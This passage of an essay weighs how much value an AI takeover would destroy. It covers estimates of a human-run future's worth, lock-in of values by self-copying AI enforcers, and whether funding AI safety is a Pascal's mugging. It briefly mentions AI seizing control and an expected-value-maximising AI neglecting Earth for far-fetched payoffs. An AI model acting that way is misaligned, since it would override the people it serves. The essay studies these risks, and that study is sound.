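The loss from a takeover is the difference in value between two futures, so H, the value of the human-run future, matters as much as A. Writers who stress the size of the future often assume H is close to 1. They estimate how many lives the reachable universe could support and assume that a safe humanity would create roughly that many good ones. Some philosophers who accept much of the argument's ethics now think H is far lower.

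### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value within humanity's reach. It describes a future that most people would gladly accept, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They live in peace, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for ways such a future could still lose most of its potential without anybody in it noticing.

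The human-run future might be too small. If people could affect 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, then on the total view a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way with flourishing lives would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. (Newberry's estimate of about 8 billion hardly changes the point.) People might also make mistakes about digital minds. If the law treated these minds as property, they could be much worse off than necessary, and they might far outnumber humans. If the law gave them votes, they could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance.

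The value of a future also depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. Someone who cares only about conscious experience would want the resources of space to go to machines in permanent bliss, a future that someone who cares about friendship, knowledge and achievement would regard as almost entirely wasted. Without taking a side, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option looks safe on every reasonable view, and that people are bad at seeing the moral disasters they live in. For most of the time since farming began, societies have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, and often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong.

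They offer a toy model to show how a single flaw could spoil a whole future. The value of the future is the product of five factors, which might include how happy people are, how free they are and how varied their lives are. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and none affects the others. A civilisation that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the value drops to about 0.07, although the average score is still 0.74.

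Each factor averages one half, so the mean future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. In this model Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, and the last column below rescales the others to it:

| Future | Product of the five factors | Share of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.065 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.07 |
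| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of futures are worse than the mean, because a few very good ones raise it. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are even half as valuable as the best feasible one. In the model, H is about 0.065 on the scale used for H and A.

That figure depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. With ten factors instead of five, the mean is about 0.02 of the best feasible future. The assumption that the factors are independent matters even more. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about other things. If all five factors always had the same score, the mean would be 1/6, or about 0.17. So the model illustrates well how one mistake could ruin a future, but it is poor evidence for any particular value of H.

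One critic objects that the factors should be able to go below zero, since a civilisation that spread suffering animals or abused digital minds across the galaxy could be worse than no civilisation. If the treatment of digital minds can score anywhere from −1 to 1, while the other four factors stay between 0 and 1, the mean value of the future is exactly 0, and preventing extinction gains nothing on average. (Two negative factors would wrongly multiply to a positive number, so a serious version of the model would need a different formula.) This objection seems right, and it matters more than the exact number of factors because it could change the sign of H.

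A low H also favours gambles with extinction that many people will find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If H is 0.065, then a 7 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee that humanity survives but no guarantee of how good its future will be. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse this gamble has a reason to put H higher. They might refuse it because they think value has an upper limit, although Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are still hard to satisfy.

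### Whether people would aim at it

The toy model leaves out deliberate effort. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to the first essay, uses this comparison to ask whether people might reach a narrow moral target by aiming for it.

People in a human-run future would have superintelligent advisers, which could correct the factual mistakes and expose the bad reasoning that cause much of today's moral disagreement. They would also be enormously rich. Spending on oneself brings less and less benefit as wealth grows, whereas rescuing a second village is worth about as much as rescuing the first. So even someone who cared only slightly about doing good might end up spending nearly all their wealth on it.

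The evidence from rich people today is discouraging. Billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would yield 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about 50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than one's rival. Unselfish wishes can also be mistaken, and a sincere believer might fill the universe with temples. Most people would probably ask the advisers how to get what they already want rather than whether they want the right things.

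Forethought also doubts that people would come to agree even after long reflection. It argues that if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, as moral realists believe, the truth about ethics may well be strange, and people could learn it and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same detailed answer. Two people who became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best, and each would regard the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted. Today's agreement on health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence that people would come to agree on the rest, because these things are useful for almost any goal.

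Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This works because the majority cares little about distant galaxies. If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, they have much less to trade. A group could also threaten to create suffering unless others paid it, and carrying out a few such threats might cancel much of the good. If only a handful of people held power, perhaps none of them would have values worth trading for.

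MacAskill's estimate has changed as he worked through these points. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. The toy model's 0.065 falls in that range by coincidence. It does not support his estimate, because nobody in the model aims at the best future, while his estimate allows for people who do.

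An H of 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the largest estimates of the loss by only a factor of 10 to 20. What such a low H implies about A is a more serious problem for the argument. Forethought considers three possibilities: hardly anyone's values converge on reflection, humans converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens, or humans, AIs and aliens all broadly converge. The usual case against an AI takeover relies on the second. But if the target is very narrow, common human preferences are probably too vague to bring all humans to it, and anything strong enough to do so, such as a compelling argument or the felt quality of an experience, might work on AIs as well. So the first and third possibilities may be more likely than the second. H is low by anyone's own standards if the first is true, and A could be fairly high if the third is.

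This is a good reason to expect a smaller gap than many people assume, but it doesn't show that there is no gap. An indifferent AI could understand every moral argument and not be moved by any of them. Some humans already want to do good for its own sake, and even a small minority of such people could account for most of H, as in the earlier example with 1 per cent of resources.

### Whether futures are nearly all good or nearly all worthless

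If almost every future were either close to worthless or close to the best, the only way to help in the long run would be to avoid the worthless ones. Bostrom recommends roughly this with his rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people acting impartially for everyone's good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

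*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the strict form of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference humanity's descendants make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or very high, and nothing people do now could produce any other outcome.

To see what goes wrong if Dichotomy is false, let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The letter x marks an action, and b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker wastes the money. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the action's gain is:

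gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact. For a strong world government that ends the risk from bioterrorism but makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable, the two terms add up to −0.04. Maxipok recommends forming the government anyway, though it would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse. If the fall is still 5 per cent but Kb is 0.065 instead of 1, both terms shrink by the same factor, so forming the government is still a mistake.

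The smaller the cut in risk, the smaller the loss of future value needed to cancel it. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the billion-dollar programme raises this by one in 100,000. If the programme also made every surviving future worse by about one part in 90,000, for instance by leaving slightly fewer people in control of AI, this would cancel the benefit. A project that instead improved every surviving future by about one part in 90,000 would do as much good as the cut in risk. Nobody could measure either an improvement that small or a one in 100,000 cut in takeover risk.

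There may also be more room to improve the future than to make it safer. Forethought gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and the future, if humanity survives, is worth 10 per cent of the best possible, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Perfect safety would raise it to 0.1, while perfect use of the future at the same level of risk would raise it to 0.8. The example doesn't account for how hard either improvement would be, and nobody really knows how to begin perfecting the use of a whole civilisation's resources.

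*Beyond Existential Risk* examines several defences of Dichotomy. One is that any society good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value will keep improving until it reaches 90 per cent. An immortal dictator is a convincing counterexample, because such a person might learn what was good and ignore it, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind. A defence based on an upper limit to value also fails, in the paper's view, partly because there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can get.

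The best defence is that the most valuable use of matter and energy might be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, in which case a civilisation that didn't choose it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. In one survey that supports this, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which is evidence against it. In the paper's thought experiment, most people would apparently prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. That suggests the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better, unless people can't imagine it. The paper concludes that nobody knows,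 which seems right, because human memories and preferences are weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet.

Even if the best use is a thousand times better, Dichotomy doesn't follow. Different groups may control different parts of space, and the share that goes to the best use could be anything from none to all. One commenter on the paper replied that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out. Almost all surviving futures would then have about the same value, and avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most. So this objection to Dichotomy is stronger if a few large groups divide space than if millions of small ones do.

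Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because someone who gives equal weight to a distribution with two clusters and to one with a single broad hump should assign substantial probability to the middle.

Another commenter thought the paper had made its target too easy to refute by requiring Dichotomy to hold almost without exception. On this view, Maxipok is a rule of thumb and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. Rival governments, for example, may find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. The commenter proposed a weaker claim: *most* arrangements that could become permanent and move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. Those arrangements would then count as existential catastrophes, and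 following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

The five-factor model gives a rough test of this claim. If people permanently fix one factor at a random score and get the others perfectly right, the chance of ending up below 0.1 is 10 per cent. The chance rises to about 60 per cent if they fix three factors at random and about 92 per cent if they fix all five. So the weaker version is plausible for a global constitution or a dictatorship that settles everything at once, but much less plausible for a single bad treaty on asteroid ownership.

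### How bad human rule could become permanent

Smaller improvements to the future are worthwhile in the long run only if they last. The effects of wars, dictatorships and reforms may all fade over thousands of years, leaving the extinction of civilisation as the only event with permanent effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this view would also undermine the long-term case for AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone would still be continuing a civilisation that humans began. Anyone who opposes an AI takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore accept that a change in who holds power, or in what they value, can last. It is then hard to deny that bad human rule could last too.

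Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or a foreign power defeated them. Advanced AI could remove all three ways out. The paper relies on an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) that people could have an AI system enforce a constitution indefinitely. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an earlier version to check that their goals have not drifted. A government with such enforcers would not depend on an army's loyalty, and if it ruled the whole world, it would have no outside rival.

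Distance could have a similar effect in space. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a far richer attacker, for instance with clouds of dust or by threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled a region first might then keep it for good, along with the values they brought. A regime doesn't need advanced AI from the start. A dictator secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive before those end.

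*Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. That judgement seems hard to confirm, and there are reasons to doubt that a locked-in system could last for millions of years. One commenter pointed out that an AI enforcer would keep learning about the world. New evidence could change how it pursued its goals, and its concepts might shift until "freedom" or "loyalty" meant something its makers would not recognise. Backing up the stored words and code may not prevent these changes in interpretation.

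MacAskill argued in 2025 that events this century could have effects as lasting as those of extinction. A reader of that work found the case for lasting effects surprisingly strong, but saw no evidence that anyone could predict whether a given effect would be good or bad. Immortality, for example, would certainly shape the future, but it might entrench old prejudices or give people time to grow wise. The objection applies less to preventing a takeover by an AI that cares about no minds at all, since doing so would fairly clearly be good.

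### How quickly an effect might fade

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quantifies how long an effect lasts. He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Cash transfers to very poor people would produce about 3,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in the year 3020. He counts the benefits of the existential-risk work only from then on.

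Later events can erase the effect. A civilisation that survived until 3020 thanks to the money might destroy itself afterwards. Or, if humanity had died out, a new civilisation might arise and take its place. In either case it no longer matters whether humans were there in 3020. If such events happen at a rate r each year, the chance that the effect is still in place after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the spending is:

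value = p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability that civilisation exists in 3020, E is the value produced on Earth each year, S is the value produced each year around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The integral runs from 3020 until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years.

Tarsney chooses figures for most of these quantities that count against existential risk work. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving until 3020 by 1 percentage point by working on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that the Earth supports 6 billion good lives at a time, that the average star supports 300 million, and that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

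Without settlement in space, the integral would come to about E/r, so making r ten times smaller would make the future ten times more valuable. A growing sphere of settlement contains stars in proportion to t³, and the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. In that case, making r ten times smaller makes the future 10,000 times more valuable. That is why r has such a large effect on Tarsney's results:

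| Rate r per year | Average years until something erases the effect | Value compared with the cash transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.000182 | 5,500 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 111,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 158 million |

Spending on survival is the better choice if r is below about 0.000182 a year. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the version published in 2023, compares it instead with vitamin A supplements, which do more good for the same money than the earlier version's alternative. That lowers the threshold to 0.000135 a year, equivalent to the 1.34 per cent per century that Thorstad started from.

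Tarsney thinks r is probably below 0.01, and sees no clear reason to rule out even 10^−20. Pessimists estimate the present risk at 20 per cent per century, or about 0.0022 a year, which is 12 times too high for the survival spending to win on his original figures. But r describes the world after 3020, and a civilisation that had lasted that long might be much safer. His other inputs could also be far too low. If settlers surrounded each star with computers running happy digital minds, the value per star would rise by more than 15 orders of magnitude, and the survival spending would win at nearly any plausible rate. His figure for p is deliberately low as well. Scaled up to a billion dollars, it would be 2 × 10^−11, which is 500,000 times smaller than the one in 100,000 assumed for the invented safety programme.

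Tarsney's model needs a change to fit an AI takeover. Its goal is that some intelligent civilisation exists, and a superintelligence that had killed everyone might satisfy that. The goal would have to be that humans, or AIs with good values, are in control. The value per star would then be the difference in value between what they would do with it and what the unaligned AI would do with it. The events that erase the effect would include a later takeover, people regaining control, and the AI's goals drifting towards something better.

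Lock-in is the claim that r is close to zero. Someone who expects humanity to lose the whole future in a takeover must believe that r is very low, at least under AI rule. If r is also low under human rule, avoiding a takeover brings an enormous and lasting benefit, but whatever values and institutions humans fix in place will last just as long. A defender of the argument cannot easily hold both that an AI's mistakes would be permanent and that humans would have endless time to correct theirs. The two cases could differ, but only if people chose to keep their institutions open to change.

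### Who else might use the galaxies

The loss also depends on what would happen to the same stars without humans. If humanity died out in a pandemic, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might eventually settle the region. Tarsney thinks such replacements would plausibly appear no more than once in a million years. For aliens, he cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. At one replacement per million years, the last row of the table, the survival spending is still worth 158 million times as much as the cash transfers, though replacements could make extinction much less than a total loss.

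Suppose that aliens would eventually take half of the galaxies that humans could have reached, and would use them about as well as humans. Ignoring the delay, human extinction would lose only half of H. If the aliens would create more than twice as much value per galaxy as humans, human expansion would make the universe worse.

An AI takeover is different because an expanding AI would probably take the galaxies itself. Aliens would lose them whether humans or the AI got there first, so the value of what aliens would have done there cancels out of H − A. It stays in only if humans and the AI would expand differently. If humans would leave room for others and the AI would not, the takeover would also prevent whatever good aliens would have done in that room. If the AI stayed near its own star, aliens could still use the rest of space, and on the total view the takeover might then be much less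 bad than people usually assume.

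## Multiply, and find where the small probabilities are

The table applies the formula for a safety programme's gain to the invented billion-dollar programme, which cuts the probability of takeover by one in 100,000. It covers four sizes of future, with the difference in value between the human-run and AI-run futures set first to 1 and then to 0.2. The alternative would save 200,000 lives now.

| What counts | Lives at stake | Lives saved, difference of 1 | Lives saved, difference of 0.2 | Cut in risk that would match the alternative, at a difference of 1 |
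|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive, if a takeover kills them all | 8 × 10^9 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Constant risk of 10% a century, 10^10 lives a century | 10^11 | 1 million | 200,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Bostrom's estimate for the Earth | 10^16 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^10 | 1 in 50 billion |
| Bostrom's estimate with digital minds | 10^52 | 10^47 | 2 × 10^46 | 1 in 5 × 10^46 |

The difference in value doesn't affect the first row, which counts only deaths. In the second row, survival is worth ten centuries of ten billion lives each, and a difference of 0.2 reduces a fivefold lead over the alternative to a tie. In the other two rows, it has no important effect. With 10^16 lives at stake, the difference would have to shrink to two in a million to produce a tie.

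The guess of one in 100,000 matters more than it may seem. Tarsney's deliberately low figure, scaled up to a billion dollars, cuts the risk by 2 × 10^−11. With 10^16 lives at stake, that saves 200,000 lives, the same number as the alternative. With 10^11 at stake, it saves two. Only someone who assumes 10^52 lives can ignore the choice between these two guesses.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in 2013. With 10^16 lives at stake, Bostrom finds that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. This is right, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8. He then gives the figure of 10^52 lives a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considers a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20:

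10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

But the published sentence values this cut at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives. Bostrom's own inputs give 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. The error understates his case, and his conclusion holds easily with either figure. Still, it is hard to trust a method for comparing charities when an error that large doesn't change the answer.

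### Pascal's mugging

Very large numbers can also support conclusions that almost nobody accepts. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

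The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the small probability that the threat is real has to be multiplied by 3^^^^3. Solomonoff induction, a formal way of assigning probabilities, gives higher probability to hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit of program halves the probability, so twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But a short program can specify 3^^^^3, so the size of the threat grows much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still leaves, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

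Yudkowsky worried about what an AI would do with such a calculation. A person would dismiss it, but a machine that maximised expected value with these probabilities might neglect the whole Earth to pursue some magical possibility. He considered giving lower probabilities to hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but this would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He had no solution, but he would have doubted his understanding of rationality rather than pay.

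*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with much smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, who had argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal trusts that promise much less. So the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10^−16.

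The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 10^18 happy days for it and works out Pascal's expected gain:

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet. He can't object to infinite values, because every quantity in the bargain is finite.

Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the payoff only after Pascal has fixed the probability. Pascal might have escaped by objecting to this order. He had just recognised that a bigger promise deserves less trust, and if his probability had kept falling in proportion to the promise, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising the offer. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends an extreme form of this reply, near-total confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, as the most promising justification for refusing to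 pay, but concedes that this policy still allows some long-shot gambles.

The policy can also make a person unable to learn. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. Someone who gave this a probability below one in 10^(10^100) would apparently have to keep disbelieving even after the stranger snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and Russell asks how far this would protect him from later muggers.

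### The mugger turns to existential risk

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that made Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another 2 pounds to keep the electricity on at its vaccine plant. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the stranger says, humanity will survive.

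Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million, for a combined probability of 10^−15. He has also agreed that 10^16 people could live on Earth in future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. When he objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, the figure drops to a tenth of a life. At the stranger's 20,000 days per life, this is 2,000 days (the dialogue says 200), which is still a good trade for one pint.

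The constant-risk model gives Pascal a better answer. If survival is worth only 10^11 lives, the pint saves 0.0001 of a life, or about two days. Two pounds given to a charity that saves a life for 5,000 dollars would do about five times as much good. But Pascal would have to be very sure of the model. If he gives even a one in 1,000 chance to a future of 10^16 lives, that possibility alone makes the pint worth 0.01 of a life, which is more than the charity would save with the same money.

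Balfour's example is closer to AI safety than Bostrom's because it takes the size of the future from the same literature as the case for AI safety, and its calculation has the same form. Whether funding AI safety is also a mugging depends on how unlikely its assumptions are. Three of them could be unlikely: that AI will take over if nobody prevents it, that the future would otherwise be vast, and that this particular programme would make the difference.

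### A takeover is not a remote possibility

Few people who have studied AI takeover give it a probability anywhere near as low as the 10^−16 that Pascal gave the mugger. Carlsmith's estimate is above 10 per cent. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent fairly typical for existential risk from all causes this century, and warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. These estimates are opinions, and others put the risk much lower, but even one in 1,000 would be far higher than Pascal's figure.

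Extremely low estimates are also hard to defend, because any argument for one may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of takeover at one in a billion. If the analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flawed analysis would leave a 1 per cent chance of takeover, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed. Bostrom makes this point about existential risks. The mugger in his paper "Pascal's Mugging" makes it too, when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible, so the argument can't by itself separate real dangers from invented ones.

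Yudkowsky objects to the comparison with Pascal's mugging. He regrets coining the phrase, because people now apply it to any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. His original puzzle needed payoffs that grow faster than the complexity penalty lowers their probability, and the observable universe, with its 10^80 atoms, contains nothing that large. He would give Bostrom's mugger less than one chance in 10^18 of keeping his promise. He also rejects any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. He thinks that with so many powerful technologies on the way, anyone who finds only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate should be able to find a better one.

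Each extra dollar will still raise the probability of success only slightly, as in any large project that either succeeds or fails. Yudkowsky considers the reasoning Pascalian only when the entire plan has a tiny chance of working. This is a fair defence of his position, since he thinks disaster is the default. But it means giving up step 4 of the argument, the claim that *even a tiny cut in risk* outweighs almost any other good.

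### How likely is a vast future?

Some critics think the small probability is the chance that humanity fills the galaxy with digital minds, not the chance of a takeover. Pointing to a high risk from AI does not answer them, and may help their case, because a civilisation in constant danger is less likely to last long enough to spread that far.

Suppose a donor gives about a 99 per cent chance to a future of 10^11 lives, a 1 per cent chance to 10^16 and a one in a million chance to 10^52. The billion-dollar programme then gains the following from each possibility:

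| Size of the future | Donor's probability | Lives saved in expectation | Chance that the future is this size and the programme prevents a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | About 99% | About 1 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^16 | 1% | 10^9 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^52 | 1 in a million | 10^41 | 1 in 100 billion |

Nearly all the expected value comes from the last row, but the first row alone is already five times as good as the alternative. A donor who relies on the first row is taking a fairly ordinary long shot. But if the difference in value between the two futures is only 0.2, the first row only equals the alternative, and the donor needs the less likely rows to justify preferring the programme.

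### Whether this programme makes the difference

People who work on AI safety often reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the probability of doom is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, accepts that the probability is high but argues that this doesn't answer the charge, because the relevant probability is that a person's action changes the outcome.

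In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but that gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that paying will affect the coin is minute. The same would be true if the stranger offered to stop an asteroid that had an even chance of hitting the Earth.

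Thornley nevertheless thinks that individuals have a high enough chance of averting an AI catastrophe, because the situation is still unsettled and most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. These connections seem like weak evidence, since readers are equally close to whoever decides on war or taxes, and most have very little influence over either. They do suggest a probability well above the stranger's, but that is easy to exceed.

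One commenter on the essay defended the reply that Thornley criticises, saying that people usually give it when discussing what governments should do, and that a government can plausibly change the odds a great deal. Another agreed with Thornley but answered the charge of mugging differently, arguing that many small actions can add up. If 10,000 programmes like the invented one each lowered the risk by one in 100,000, together they would eliminate a 10 per cent risk. They would cost 10 trillion dollars, or 12,500 dollars for each of the 800 million deaths prevented in expectation. It would be odd to call the whole effort worthwhile but every programme in it a mugging. But this calculation holds only if the last programme works as well as the first, and the argument doesn't justify a programme that belongs to a hopeless plan.

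Societies also routinely act on very small probabilities. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a fatal crash from that cause is rarer than one in a million flights, yet nobody thinks pilots waste their time practising for engine failures. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although one hits the Earth less than once in a million centuries on some estimates. Voting is similar. In an election with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be roughly 1/N, but the result affects about N people. If the better party would make each of them 1,000 dollars better off, a vote for it is worth around 1,000 dollars to the public, however many voters there are.

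By that standard, acting on a chance of one in 100,000 is ordinary prudence. The examples give much less support to acting on one in 100 billion, and their probabilities are also better supported by evidence than those in AI safety. Airlines know their failure rates from millions of flights, and asteroid estimates rest on craters and surveys of the sky. On one proposal, a probability is "Pascalian" only if it is extremely small and lacks this kind of support, so even a one in a trillion chance could be a good reason to act if astronomers had measured it well. The invented programme's one in 100,000 is too large to count as Pascalian if it is roughly right, but no measurement supports it, and the true figure might be a million times smaller.

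### Shrinking a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that rough estimates need correcting even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. If donors took every estimate at face value, they would rank giving $1,000 to medical research, on a wild guess that it would save two lives, above ruining a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child.

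He explains the remedy with a website that ranks beers. The site gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, and averages them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher. The imaginary reviews represent a *prior*, which is what a person should expect before seeing the particular evidence.

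For charities, Karnofsky uses a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Suppose that the value of actions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X has an error with standard deviation s. The best guess is then the average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

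An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. If the error is 10, it shrinks to about 0.1. For a mugger's claim, the error is about as large as the claim, so s equals X and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is close to 1/X when X is large, so a larger promise is worth less. If we instead assumed only a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is nonsense, the value would be 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes.

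To apply this to the programme, let one unit be 200,000 lives, the amount a billion dollars can do elsewhere, and let the error in each estimate be as large as the estimate:

| Lives saved before adjustment | Lives saved after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 million | 38,000 |
| 10^11 | 0.4 |
| 10^47 | 4 × 10^−37 |

The alternative's expected value hardly falls, because the evidence for it is good. If its error is 10 per cent, it falls from 200,000 lives to 198,000, which is still higher than the value in any row of the table.

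The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution treats extreme values as nearly impossible: ten standard deviations from the mean, its density is about 10^−22 of its peak. Surveys of asteroids are a difficult case for such a prior. On one rough calculation, about 100 million dollars ruled out an impact that had a one in a million chance of causing extinction within a century. If the future holds 10^16 lives, and people would have deflected any asteroid they found, this saved 10^10 lives in expectation, or 500,000 times as many as the same money could save at 5,000 dollars each. The prior says that nothing so effective exists. (With 10^11 future lives, the advantage falls to a factor of five.)

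A log-normal prior, which applies the same formula to the number of zeros, reduces large estimates much less. Suppose the prior centres on 200,000 lives with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the estimate's error is a factor of 1,000. The adjustment then divides the number of extra zeros by ten. An estimate of 10^11 lives shrinks to about 740,000, and 10^47 shrinks to about 3 billion. These are medians, and the means would be higher. With this prior, the programme beats the alternative in both cases, and larger claims again lead to larger adjusted estimates.

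Nobody has good evidence about which prior is right for work on existential risk. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution suits the mugger. Karnofsky thinks people can rarely make the adjustment by formula. He relies partly on intuition and trusts a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of argument support it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* returns to the point that a well-understood estimate and a poorly understood one should not be treated as equivalent just because the same multiplication produces both. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust 10^47, but it doesn't supply a replacement number. It may also count the same doubts twice if the original estimate already allowed for them.

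### The leverage penalty

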